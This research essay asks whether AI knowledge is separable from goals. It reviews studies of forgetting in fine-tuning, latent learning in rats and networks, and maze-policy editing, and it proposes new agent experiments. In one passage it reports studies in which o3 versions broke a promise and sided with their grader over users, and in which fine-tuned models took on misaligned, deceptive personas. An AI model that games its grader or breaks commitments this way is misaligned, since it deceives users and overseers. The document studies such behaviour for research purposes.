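In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning. They trained a small language model, Qwen 2.5 3B, on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools. For each task, they trained dozens of versions with different settings, then tested them on unrelated material such as general knowledge and common sense. The unrelated scores hardly changed as the model improved at its new task through reinforcement learning, whereas with supervised fine-tuning it reached similar skill only by losing ability elsewhere.

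Shenfeld and colleagues explain the difference by how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. They measure this with the KL divergence, which for original probabilities p and new probabilities q is

KL(q‖p) = Σ q · log₂(q / p)

Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and that both B and C count as correct. Reinforcement learning strengthens the correct answers the model already gives. If it removes A and keeps the ratio of B to C, the model answers B 75% of the time and C 25%, a divergence of 1.3 bits from the original model. Supervised fine-tuning on examples where the answer is always C produces a divergence of 3.3 bits, though the resulting model is no more correct.

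The best predictor of forgetting was the same measure with p and q swapped. It accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in the language models. In the image experiment, the researchers could also work out which correct labels would move the network least. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so forgetting seems to depend on how far the network moves rather than on the training method.

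*Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning owes much of its bad reputation to poorly chosen settings. In one comparison, gentler training scored 1 point lower on the new task but kept 9 points more on the old ones. Gentler settings didn't always prevent losses, however. A model trained on bar exam questions with the best supervised settings gained 23 points and lost 10 elsewhere. A method in which the model learns from its own answers, guided by a copy of itself that can see the example, gained 27 and lost 5.

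Most of the losses Joshi and colleagues found were on tests where the model has to write something, such as code or a mathematical solution. Scores on multiple-choice tests, including general knowledge, stayed fairly stable. The researchers suggest that multiple-choice versions of the same tests could help distinguish lost knowledge from knowledge that has become hard to elicit.

Work on robots suggests the same thing. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) trained robot-control models on one task after another. The models forgot little with reinforcement learning and a great deal with supervised fine-tuning. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined a small language model and found that reinforcement learning preserved more of its original circuits, though the model learned the new task more slowly.

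These studies reach different conclusions about which method causes less forgetting, but all of them found that a model can improve a lot on a new task and keep most of what it knew. They are limited as evidence on whether knowledge can be separated from goals, because none of them replaced a model's goal. A model that learns to answer chemistry questions correctly has gained a skill that doesn't conflict with what it did before.

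### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Researchers can also hold an agent's goal fixed and change what it knows. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 to test whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to please its grader, even when its users or developers want something else. A model's ordinary behaviour can't settle this, because the grader usually rewards what the developers intend.

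They took four versions of o3, saved at different points in a run of reinforcement learning that included no safety training. They made two copies of each version and trained both on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only what each party wanted, never how AI systems responded, so that the model would have no behaviour to imitate. For a style f, the researchers then calculated

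gap = logit R(grader prefers f, users don't) − logit R(users prefer f, grader doesn't)

where R is how often the model uses f, and logit R is ln(R / (1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

The two copies start with identical weights, so earlier reinforcement learning has affected both equally, and they receive the same amount and kind of further training. A difference in their behaviour should therefore come from the difference in their beliefs. Repeating the procedure on an earlier and a later version of the model shows what more reinforcement learning changes.

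Højmark and colleagues also tried a more serious conflict, in which one party wanted the task completed at any cost and the other, either the grader or OpenAI's leadership, wanted honesty. They asked the model to promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, then gave it a task that it could complete only by breaking the promise. These are the rates at which it did so:

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards completing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
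|---|---|---|
| Early in reinforcement learning | 40% | 24% |
| Late in reinforcement learning | 87% | 9% |

The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. In tests of coding style, averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader also grew during training, while the gaps between users, leadership and European law (included as a control) changed much less. The late version was therefore not simply better at acting on whatever it had read.

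The experiment partly avoids Taylor's problem of distinguishing beliefs from values by choices alone, because the researchers changed the models' beliefs. The models learned a fact by predicting text, then used it to serve a tendency that reinforcement learning had strengthened. This is decent evidence that the models' beliefs and values are separate enough for one to change while the other persists.

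The separation isn't perfectly clean, though. Both copies of the early version broke their promises much less often after reading the documents than that version had before. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the documents made honesty more salient whichever side the grader was on, so the training changed more than the intended belief. They did not check broadly for other side effects, and their evidence about the effect of more training comes from a single run.

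### Is pretraining a kind of goal training?

If knowledge is separable from goals, it should survive a change of goal, and in these experiments most of it did. A sceptic can reply that the knowledge was never tied to a particular goal. People wrote the pretraining text for many purposes, such as teaching a recipe, settling a lawsuit or selling a car. To predict all of it, a model needs facts that matter to all of those purposes, much as the goal-conditioned agents needed facts that mattered to all of their goals. Such broad knowledge should therefore survive when a developer adds a goal afterwards.

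This is a strong objection to using language models as evidence about AlphaZero, which did train for a single goal. People who believe knowledge can be separated from goals and people who doubt it both expect a language model to keep its general knowledge, so observing this barely favours either view.

Prediction is still an objective, and it affects what a model learns, as Chess-GPT's estimate of its players' skill showed. The training text may also influence a model's goals. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* discusses the worry that models form expectations about how AI systems behave from what people write about dangerous AI, and then behave that way themselves. If so, pretraining gives a model some of its tendencies as well as its knowledge.

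The objection is also weaker against goal-swapping, which doesn't depend on where the knowledge came from. Language models come much closer to goal-swapping than AlphaZero does. They also matter more for forecasting than a chess program does, because they are the kind of system AI companies are building.

To answer the objection directly, researchers would need facts that a model learned only because they helped it earn reward. They could invent a software tool that no document describes and have a model learn the tool's quirks through reinforcement learning on one kind of task. They could then train the model towards a conflicting goal and see whether it still used what it knew about the tool. The sceptic would be right if the model kept its knowledge from pretraining but lost its knowledge of the tool.

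### A new persona or a new goal

Emergent misalignment may be a change of character, though it looks like a change of goal. A model that has learned to predict text by many kinds of people can write in the voice of any of them, including malicious ones. Domingues and colleagues describe one explanation, in which narrow fine-tuning strengthens a "misaligned persona" already in the model. On that view, a model that argues for wiping out humanity has no more acquired that final goal than a novelist who writes a villain's speech.

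Narrow fine-tuning seems to build on something already present in the model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded a model's internal activity on the test questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings they could predict how badly the fine-tuned model would answer particular questions. They could do this even when the recordings came from a model that had only been pretrained.

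The bad behaviour is also patchy. Domingues and colleagues found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment often misbehaved in quite different ways. Deception increased in every model, though only slightly in one, while willingness to help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons changed much less. An agent with a new final goal would presumably pursue it wherever it could, but it might hide the goal when that was useful.

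Højmark and colleagues' results leave a similar gap, because their definition of reward-seeking covers both models that seek the grader's approval for its own sake and models that seek it as a means to something else.

The distinction between persona and goal may matter less for separability than it seems. If a model's helpful and malicious personas both use the same knowledge of chemistry, that knowledge is not tied to either. But the model may have learned to switch between personas during pretraining, just as Chess-GPT learned to imitate both strong and weak players. These experiments therefore show that knowledge is shared among characters the model could already play, but not that the model could use it to pursue a goal unlike anything in its training text.

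### What a longer training run could test

All of these results might also change with more training or in smaller copies of a large model. Turner and gwern disagreed about how more training affects game-playing agents, and gwern expected smaller copies to lose much of the large model's irrelevant knowledge.

Most of the fine-tuning described here was brief. Domingues and colleagues trained each model on its data once, and Joshi and colleagues used two passes in their main experiments. Schreiber and Goldstein found that emergent misalignment tends to appear late. They saved each model at regular intervals during about 40 steps of training. When misalignment appeared, the last safe version had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. In one run of the largest model, the last safe version came after eight steps. So training can keep changing a model's behaviour outside its task after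 the model has mostly learned that task, and perhaps it can keep changing the model's knowledge too.

Shenfeld and colleagues give a reason to doubt that reinforcement learning would eventually remove everything unnecessary. They prove that, under certain conditions, it converges on the perfect policy closest to the model's starting point, after which training no longer changes the model. But real neural networks don't meet all the conditions, and the theorem covers only the model's answers on the new task. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that large language models are hard to train to convergence this way. They did so only with a small image network, which still lost some of its earlier knowledge, though more slowly than with ordinary supervised training.

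A longer run could test this. Researchers would train a model on one narrow task until its reward stopped rising, then keep training it for many times as long while regularly testing it with multiple-choice questions on unrelated subjects. A steady decline in scores after the reward had levelled off would suggest that training removes unused knowledge, while stable scores would support Turner's doubts. If scores fell, the researchers could briefly retrain the model on a few questions from each subject. If its scores on the other questions then recovered quickly, that would mean the model had never lost the knowledge.

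gwern's prediction about smaller copies needs a different experiment. Shenfeld and colleagues trained one model on the outputs of another that had been through reinforcement learning, and it forgot no more than the other had. But that model started with earlier knowledge of its own to keep. A closer test would train a small new model only on a large one's behaviour at a single job, then measure how much else it had picked up.

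Longer training would help less with the other two objections. It might show whether a misaligned persona becomes more consistent across situations, as a settled goal should, but even a consistent persona could still be a role the model plays rather than a goal it has. Extra training also would not change the fact that the model got most of its knowledge from text written for other purposes.

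## Environments in which many facts do not affect the reward

Psychologists have long asked whether rats learn things they have no present use for. In 1929, Hugh Blodgett introduced the term latent learning for learning that an animal doesn't yet show in its behaviour. The term now usually means learning something that doesn't help with the current task but could help with a later one.

Blodgett let rats run through a maze several times without food, then put food at the end to see how their performance changed. *Tell me why*, an article on episodic memory, summarizes a well-known version that Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran in 1930. One group of hungry rats found food at the end of the maze every day and steadily got faster. A second group never found food and improved little. A third group found food only from the eleventh day on. These rats soon caught up with the first group and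 then became slightly faster. Tolman concluded that they had been building a "cognitive map" of the maze all along.

This is good evidence that rats can learn a maze without being fed for it, but weaker evidence that their knowledge was separable from their goal, because they needed much the same knowledge before and after the food appeared. Getting out of the maze was a small reward, so the unfed rats also had some reason to learn the way to the end.

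### Rats whose goal changed

A better test changes what the rat wants. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) describes rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty and ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When the same rats were later hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right place. Other experimenters made the test stricter by running thirsty rats through a maze that contained food, when its location had almost no effect on their reward, and then making them hungry instead.

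The evidence from these stricter tests was much less clear. *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957), a doctoral thesis, reports that experiments like Blodgett's mostly agreed, whereas those that changed the rat's needs had produced "highly contradictory" results. So the best-supported finding came from the design that gives the least evidence about whether knowledge can be separated from goals.

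The thesis also describes experiments on what rats learn when they explore. Rats that had spent six hours in a maze with dead ends were later better at finding food there than rats that had spent the time in a smaller maze. But exploring gave no advantage if the dead ends were closed off during exploration and opened for the test, or if the maze had no dead ends. The thesis concludes that the rats had mainly learned to avoid dead ends, not to picture the whole maze. Each of the first two experiments used only 21 rats, however, so a modest benefit could easily have gone unnoticed.

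Another of Tolman's experiments tested whether rats would take a shortcut to food when their usual winding path was blocked. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis, found that the result replicates poorly and found little evidence that rats take the shortcut. This finding is a reason to doubt that rats' maps are very detailed, although the experiment didn't test latent learning, since the rats wanted food throughout.

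### Facts a network can recite but not use

Lampinen and colleagues argue that neural networks mostly lack latent learning. They call what a model has observed x, its task t and the correct output f(x, t). During training, the model sees x with t. It then gets another task, t′, whose answer also follows from x, but it no longer sees x. The researchers expect the model to fail even if it learned t′ from other examples and could easily do it if shown x.

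Their simplest example is a model that has learned the sentence "Plato taught Aristotle" and practised answering whom Plato taught. They predict this pattern:

| | Whom did Plato teach? | Who taught Aristotle? |
|---|---|---|
| With the sentence in view | Right | Right |
| From memory | Right | Usually wrong |

Small language models trained on invented facts behaved this way, with almost no success in the last case.

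In a test with codes, a model learned to recite 4,096 codebooks, each listing a replacement for each of 40 symbols, and to encode messages with them. For some codebooks, the researchers left certain symbols out of the training messages but kept them in the lists. The model could recite the full list from memory, and it could encode the omitted symbols when it had the list in view. But it almost always failed to encode them from memory.

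Finding the list in this model with a probe would therefore be weak evidence that the model could use it for a new purpose. The model didn't always fail, though. In a test with more natural text, it did fairly well when it could rely on associations, for example by inferring that eagles have wings because other birds do.

### Objects passed on the way to something else

Lampinen and colleagues based another test on the rat experiments. An agent moves through a maze of small rooms and sees only the 5×5 grid of squares around it. Each maze contains 20 objects, 15 of which serve as goals during training. The agent passes the other five many times but never has to go to them. The five differ between mazes, so the agent has practised going to the same kinds of object in other mazes. The test is whether it can go straight to one of the five.

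Some agents were trained by reinforcement learning in 3,072 mazes, and others were trained to imitate the best routes in 100 smaller mazes. Both kinds learned to reach their usual goals from new starting points but did much worse with the five other objects. Some of their remaining success came from wandering until they found the object.

The researchers then gave other agents records of relevant episodes during both training and testing. These agents reached the five objects significantly more often, though still much less often than they reached their usual goals. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that learning stored in a network's weights is tied to the task that produced it, and that memory of particular episodes lets an agent use the same experience more flexibly. In animals, damage to the hippocampus, which is important for such memories, impairs some kinds of latent learning but not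 others.

The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of memory, because the researchers chose which episodes the agent would see. In the imitation version, every record came from the right maze, showed or named the object, and began at or near the agent's current position. An agent that had to search its own past would probably do worse. These agents also seem to have needed varied training to learn to use old experience for a new goal. Reinforcement-learning agents with these records still did badly on the five objects if they had trained on only 100 mazes, or if each episode had only one goal instead of several in a row.

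The agents in the maze did not train on reward alone, so the result doesn't prove that training on reward removes irrelevant facts. Those trained by reinforcement learning also had to reconstruct what they saw, and the imitators had to predict their observations as well as their actions. Predicting what will come into view often requires remembering where objects are, though reconstructing an object already in view does not. Lampinen and colleagues did not probe for the locations of the five objects, so the agents may have stored the locations in a form they couldn't use, or not stored them at all.

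*Phasor Agents* (2026) offers some evidence that keeping records helps. It let agents explore without reward, then tested them when a goal first appeared, before any rewarded practice. Dyna-Q, an older method, stores each observed step and plans from those records, so it does not need to know the goal in advance. It succeeded 65.8% of the time, far more often than the paper's own brain-inspired agents.

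### Language models that practise without reward

Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology*, appear to reach the opposite conclusion. They report that language models show latent learning, because practice without reward improves them and prepares them to learn more once rewards begin.

Their method starts from a common form of reinforcement learning in which the model writes several answers to each question. The training strengthens or weakens each answer according to its advantage, which is how far its reward is above or below the group's average:

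advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

In the unrewarded phase, the researchers ignored whether the answers were right and set every advantage to 1. The model therefore learned from all of its own answers, good and bad, with limits on how far it could move from its earlier behaviour. These are average scores on six sets of mathematical problems:

| Model | Before training | After unrewarded practice | After rewarded training only | After unrewarded practice, then rewards |
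|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 7.8 | 12.1 | 22.2 | 23.8 |
| Llama 3B | 17.8 | 25.8 | 39.1 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B | 9.4 | 22.3 | 40.6 | 41.3 |
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.5 | 30.9 | 32.4 | 35.5 |
| Qwen 3B | 40.1 | 42.8 | 43.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen 7B | 49.0 | 52.0 | 54.8 | 55.6 |

Every model improved without reward, but the benefit that remained after rewarded training was small. The largest was 3.1 points, for Qwen 1.5B, and about four-fifths of that came from five extra correct answers in two short mathematics contests. Each figure is the best average a model reached during training, which favours versions that scored well by chance. In tests of operating a computer or phone, a smaller model improved a great deal without reward, while a larger one often got slightly worse.

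The unrewarded phase gave the models questions but no new facts about mathematics. It probably made them more consistent at giving answers they could already produce. That could explain how Llama 8B went from 23% to 64% on school word problems without anyone telling it which answers were right.

Xiong and colleagues also prove that this kind of practice can't make a model worse on average, provided the model's recent changes already favour better answers. If the model hasn't changed yet, the formula in their proof leaves it as it was, so the theorem doesn't explain where the first improvement comes from.

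The two papers don't really conflict. Xiong and colleagues removed the reward but kept the task, as Blodgett did, whereas Lampinen and colleagues changed the task, as in the experiments where rats were thirsty at first and hungry later. A model can benefit from unrewarded practice at mathematics and still be unable to apply a fact it learned for one purpose to another. The results would conflict if the models in the first study had picked up facts irrelevant to the mathematics and later used them for something else, but Xiong and colleagues didn't test for this.

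### Moving the target of a maze-solving network

The agents in Lampinen and colleagues' mazes had to remember where things were. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied an agent that could see its whole maze, and they changed its target without retraining it.

Earlier researchers had trained the network to reach a piece of cheese that was always within a 5×5 region at the top right of the maze. When the cheese could be anywhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner. In about 5,200 mazes where the two routes diverged, it reached the cheese 71% of the time.

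Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network, which has 128 channels. Each channel is a 16×16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze. In 11 of the channels, activity was high wherever the cheese was. The researchers replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. When the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, 40% of the replacements changed the agent's preferred move at the point where the two routes diverged. When the cheese was in the same place, 11% did. So the channels carry mostly, but not only, the location of the cheese.

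The researchers then removed the cheese and raised a single activation, out of 32,768, at the point in one channel that corresponded to a chosen square. The agent often went towards that square. To measure this, they took the shortest path to each square and calculated the average probability (a geometric mean) that the agent would take the right step:

average step probability = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

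Across all squares in 13×13 mazes, editing one channel gave an average probability of 0.647 for each step on the path to the target, and editing all 11 gave 0.695. If every step of a ten-step path had a probability of 0.647, the agent would follow the whole path without a mistake only 1.3% of the time, or 2.6% at 0.695. It could still arrive after a detour, so none of these figures is the share of runs that reached the target. Placing real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track the cheese in other ways.

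The agent evidently reused some of its knowledge of how to navigate, because the edit supplied only a location and the rest of the network still had to find a route there around walls that differed in every maze. Reuse was weaker for squares far from the agent's usual route to the top-right corner. The fraction of navigation knowledge that carried over is hard to estimate, because nobody compared the edited agent with a new one trained to reach the same squares.

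It is also unclear whether the edit changed the agent's goal. The agent may still have been looking for cheese but responding as if it were somewhere else. In another experiment, Mini and colleagues subtracted the activity that the cheese normally produced, and the agent usually behaved as if the cheese were hidden. That looks more like a change of belief than of goal, though the distinction may not be sharp, given Taylor's argument about probability and utility.

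Every target was a place in the maze. The network had learned to go to cheese in many positions, so it already needed some way to handle a changing target, much like a goal-conditioned agent. The walls mattered for reaching any target, and they were always in view. The experiment therefore shows that an agent can reuse reward-relevant knowledge for a similar goal, but it doesn't show whether the agent would remember something it had never needed.

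### An experiment with flags, bells and rugs

Researchers could use a building with eight numbered rooms around a circular corridor. Each room contains a flag, a bell and a rug. There are eight colours, and each appears on one flag, one bell and one rug. Before every episode, a program shuffles the flags, the bells and the rugs separately, so an agent can't infer the positions of one kind of object from those of the others.

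Each episode begins with a tour of the eight rooms, in random order and with equal time in each. The agent can see only the room it is in, so it has to remember the rest. The program then puts it in the corridor, where it can see no flags, bells or rugs, and shows it a sign with a colour on it. The episode ends when the agent enters a room, so it can't search. Guessing would succeed one time in eight.

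The researchers would use three rewards:

- **Reward A** is for entering the room with the flag of the colour on the sign.
- **Reward B** is for entering the room one place clockwise from the *bell* of that colour.
- **Reward A2** is for entering the room one place clockwise from the *flag* of that colour.

The main agent trains on reward A alone, then learns either B or A2. Both new rewards add the same rule about moving clockwise, but A2 depends on facts the agent already needed for A, while B depends on facts that didn't affect A. The rugs don't affect any of the three rewards.

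Unlike a chessboard, this world has no opponent who could make a neglected bell decide the result. The agent also sees bells as often as flags on the tour, so if it knew less about bells, a lack of experience couldn't be the reason, although it could be for the taxi-route networks. To check whether bells are just harder to remember, the researchers would repeat the experiment with the objects in different roles, so that bells or rugs sometimes determine reward A.

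The agent needs two parts. A memory network updates a list of numbers after each room, and a choice network uses that list and the sign to decide where to go. Four other agents would serve as controls:

- An **untrained agent** shows how much a probe can recover from a random memory network, which will keep some trace of everything it receives.
- A **fresh agent** learns B or A2 from scratch.
- A **corridor agent** first learns to enter the room whose number is on the sign. It learns to move around and read signs, but has no reason to remember any of the objects.
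- A **recall agent** trains on reward A and must also report the colour of every object after the tour.

The recall agent's loss is

L = L_A + λ · L_recall

where L_A is the loss for reward A, L_recall is the error in its reports, and λ sets how much they count. Like the decoder that Guei and colleagues added to MuZero, this term pushes the agent to store facts it doesn't need for its reward. The recall agent therefore checks whether the tests work. If they can't find bells in its memory, failing to find them in the main agent's memory would mean nothing.

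### Probing and editing the agent's memory

After each tour, linear probes would test whether the positions of the flags, bells and rugs can be read from the memory network. None of the objects is still in view, so the network can't be copying the positions from its current input. Before any training on B, the main agent should remember bells and rugs about equally well, because neither has affected its reward. A consistent difference would suggest a mistake in the design.

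Researchers would then edit the agent's memory to test whether the agent uses the information the probes find. Suppose the red flag is in room 2, and the researchers edit the memory so that the probe's output for the flag is room 5. If the sign is red, an agent trained on reward A should now go to room 5. The same kind of edit to its memory of a bell should not change where the agent goes.

The edit is more informative after the agent has learned reward B. The researchers would use the probe from before that training to alter the agent's memory so that it places the red bell in room 5 instead of room 2. If the agent then goes to room 6 instead of room 3, it is using a record of the bells that it already kept when it had no use for them. If it still goes to room 3, it has probably learned a new way to remember bells.

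Another test would freeze the memory network after training on A and train only the choice network on reward B. Without the freeze, an agent might learn B quickly even if it hadn't remembered any bells during A. It might, for instance, have learned a general method for matching colours to rooms, which it could soon apply to bells instead of flags. An agent with a frozen memory network can't make that change, so it can succeed at B only if its memory already keeps the bells. Freezing an untrained memory network in the same way would show how well a random memory does.

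### What the two hypotheses predict

The codebook experiment suggests that the agent may store information about the bells but be unable to use it easily, which would fall between the value-shaped and goal-general hypotheses.

| Measure | Value-shaped | Goal-general | Stored but hard to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe for bells after training on A | No better than in the untrained agent | Nearly as good as for flags | Better than in the untrained agent |
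| Practice saved on B | About the same as for the corridor agent | Nearly as much as on A2 | Little more than for the corridor agent |
| Reward B with a frozen memory | No better than with an untrained memory | Nearly as good as A2 with the same frozen memory | Slow or poor learning |
| Old bell edits after training on B | Little effect | The agent changes rooms | Little effect |

The researchers would count how many episodes each agent needs to reach 90% success with its whole network free to learn. The practice saved is the percentage by which that count is lower than a fresh agent's.

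Some of the saving on B would come from knowing how to move around and read signs. The corridor agent provides an estimate of that part, which the researchers can subtract:

reuse = (saving on B − corridor agent's saving on B) / (saving on A2 − corridor agent's saving on A2)

A score of 0 would mean that training on reward A helped with B no more than learning to move around did. A score of 1 would mean that training on A helped with bells as much as with flags. The measure makes sense only if training on A saves clearly more practice on A2 than corridor training does.

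All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Earlier training | Episodes needed for A2 | Saving on A2 | Episodes needed for B | Saving on B | Reuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fresh agent) | 200,000 | – | 200,000 | – | – |
| Corridor only | 150,000 | 25% | 150,000 | 25% | – |
| Reward A, if value-shaped | 40,000 | 80% | 150,000 | 25% | 0 |
| Reward A, if partly general | 40,000 | 80% | 100,000 | 50% | 0.45 |
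| Reward A, if goal-general | 40,000 | 80% | 50,000 | 75% | 0.91 |

The reuse score in the last row is (0.75 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25), or 0.91. The agent in the value-shaped row still saves a quarter of the practice on B, which could be mistaken for evidence of separable knowledge without the corridor agent for comparison. A high score could also come from the general method for matching colours to rooms, so the researchers should read it alongside the frozen-memory test.

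The researchers should repeat all of this with several training runs, different memory sizes, and agents saved long after their success on reward A has levelled off. If gwern is right, the agents should gradually forget the bells as training continues, even when their memory has plenty of room. If Turner's doubts are justified, agents with a large memory might remember the bells indefinitely. Agents with a small memory would probably forget the bells either way, because they would need the space for flags.

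This version tests what the agent remembers within an episode. To test knowledge stored in its weights, as Lampinen and colleagues did, the researchers could use several hundred buildings in which the objects never move. The agent would tour each building many times while training on reward A. The tours would then stop, and the agent would learn reward B in some of the buildings and be tested on it in the others, where it had never needed the bells. If it failed there but succeeded after seeing a recording of one old tour, it would have learned how to earn reward B but lacked usable knowledge of where the bells were.
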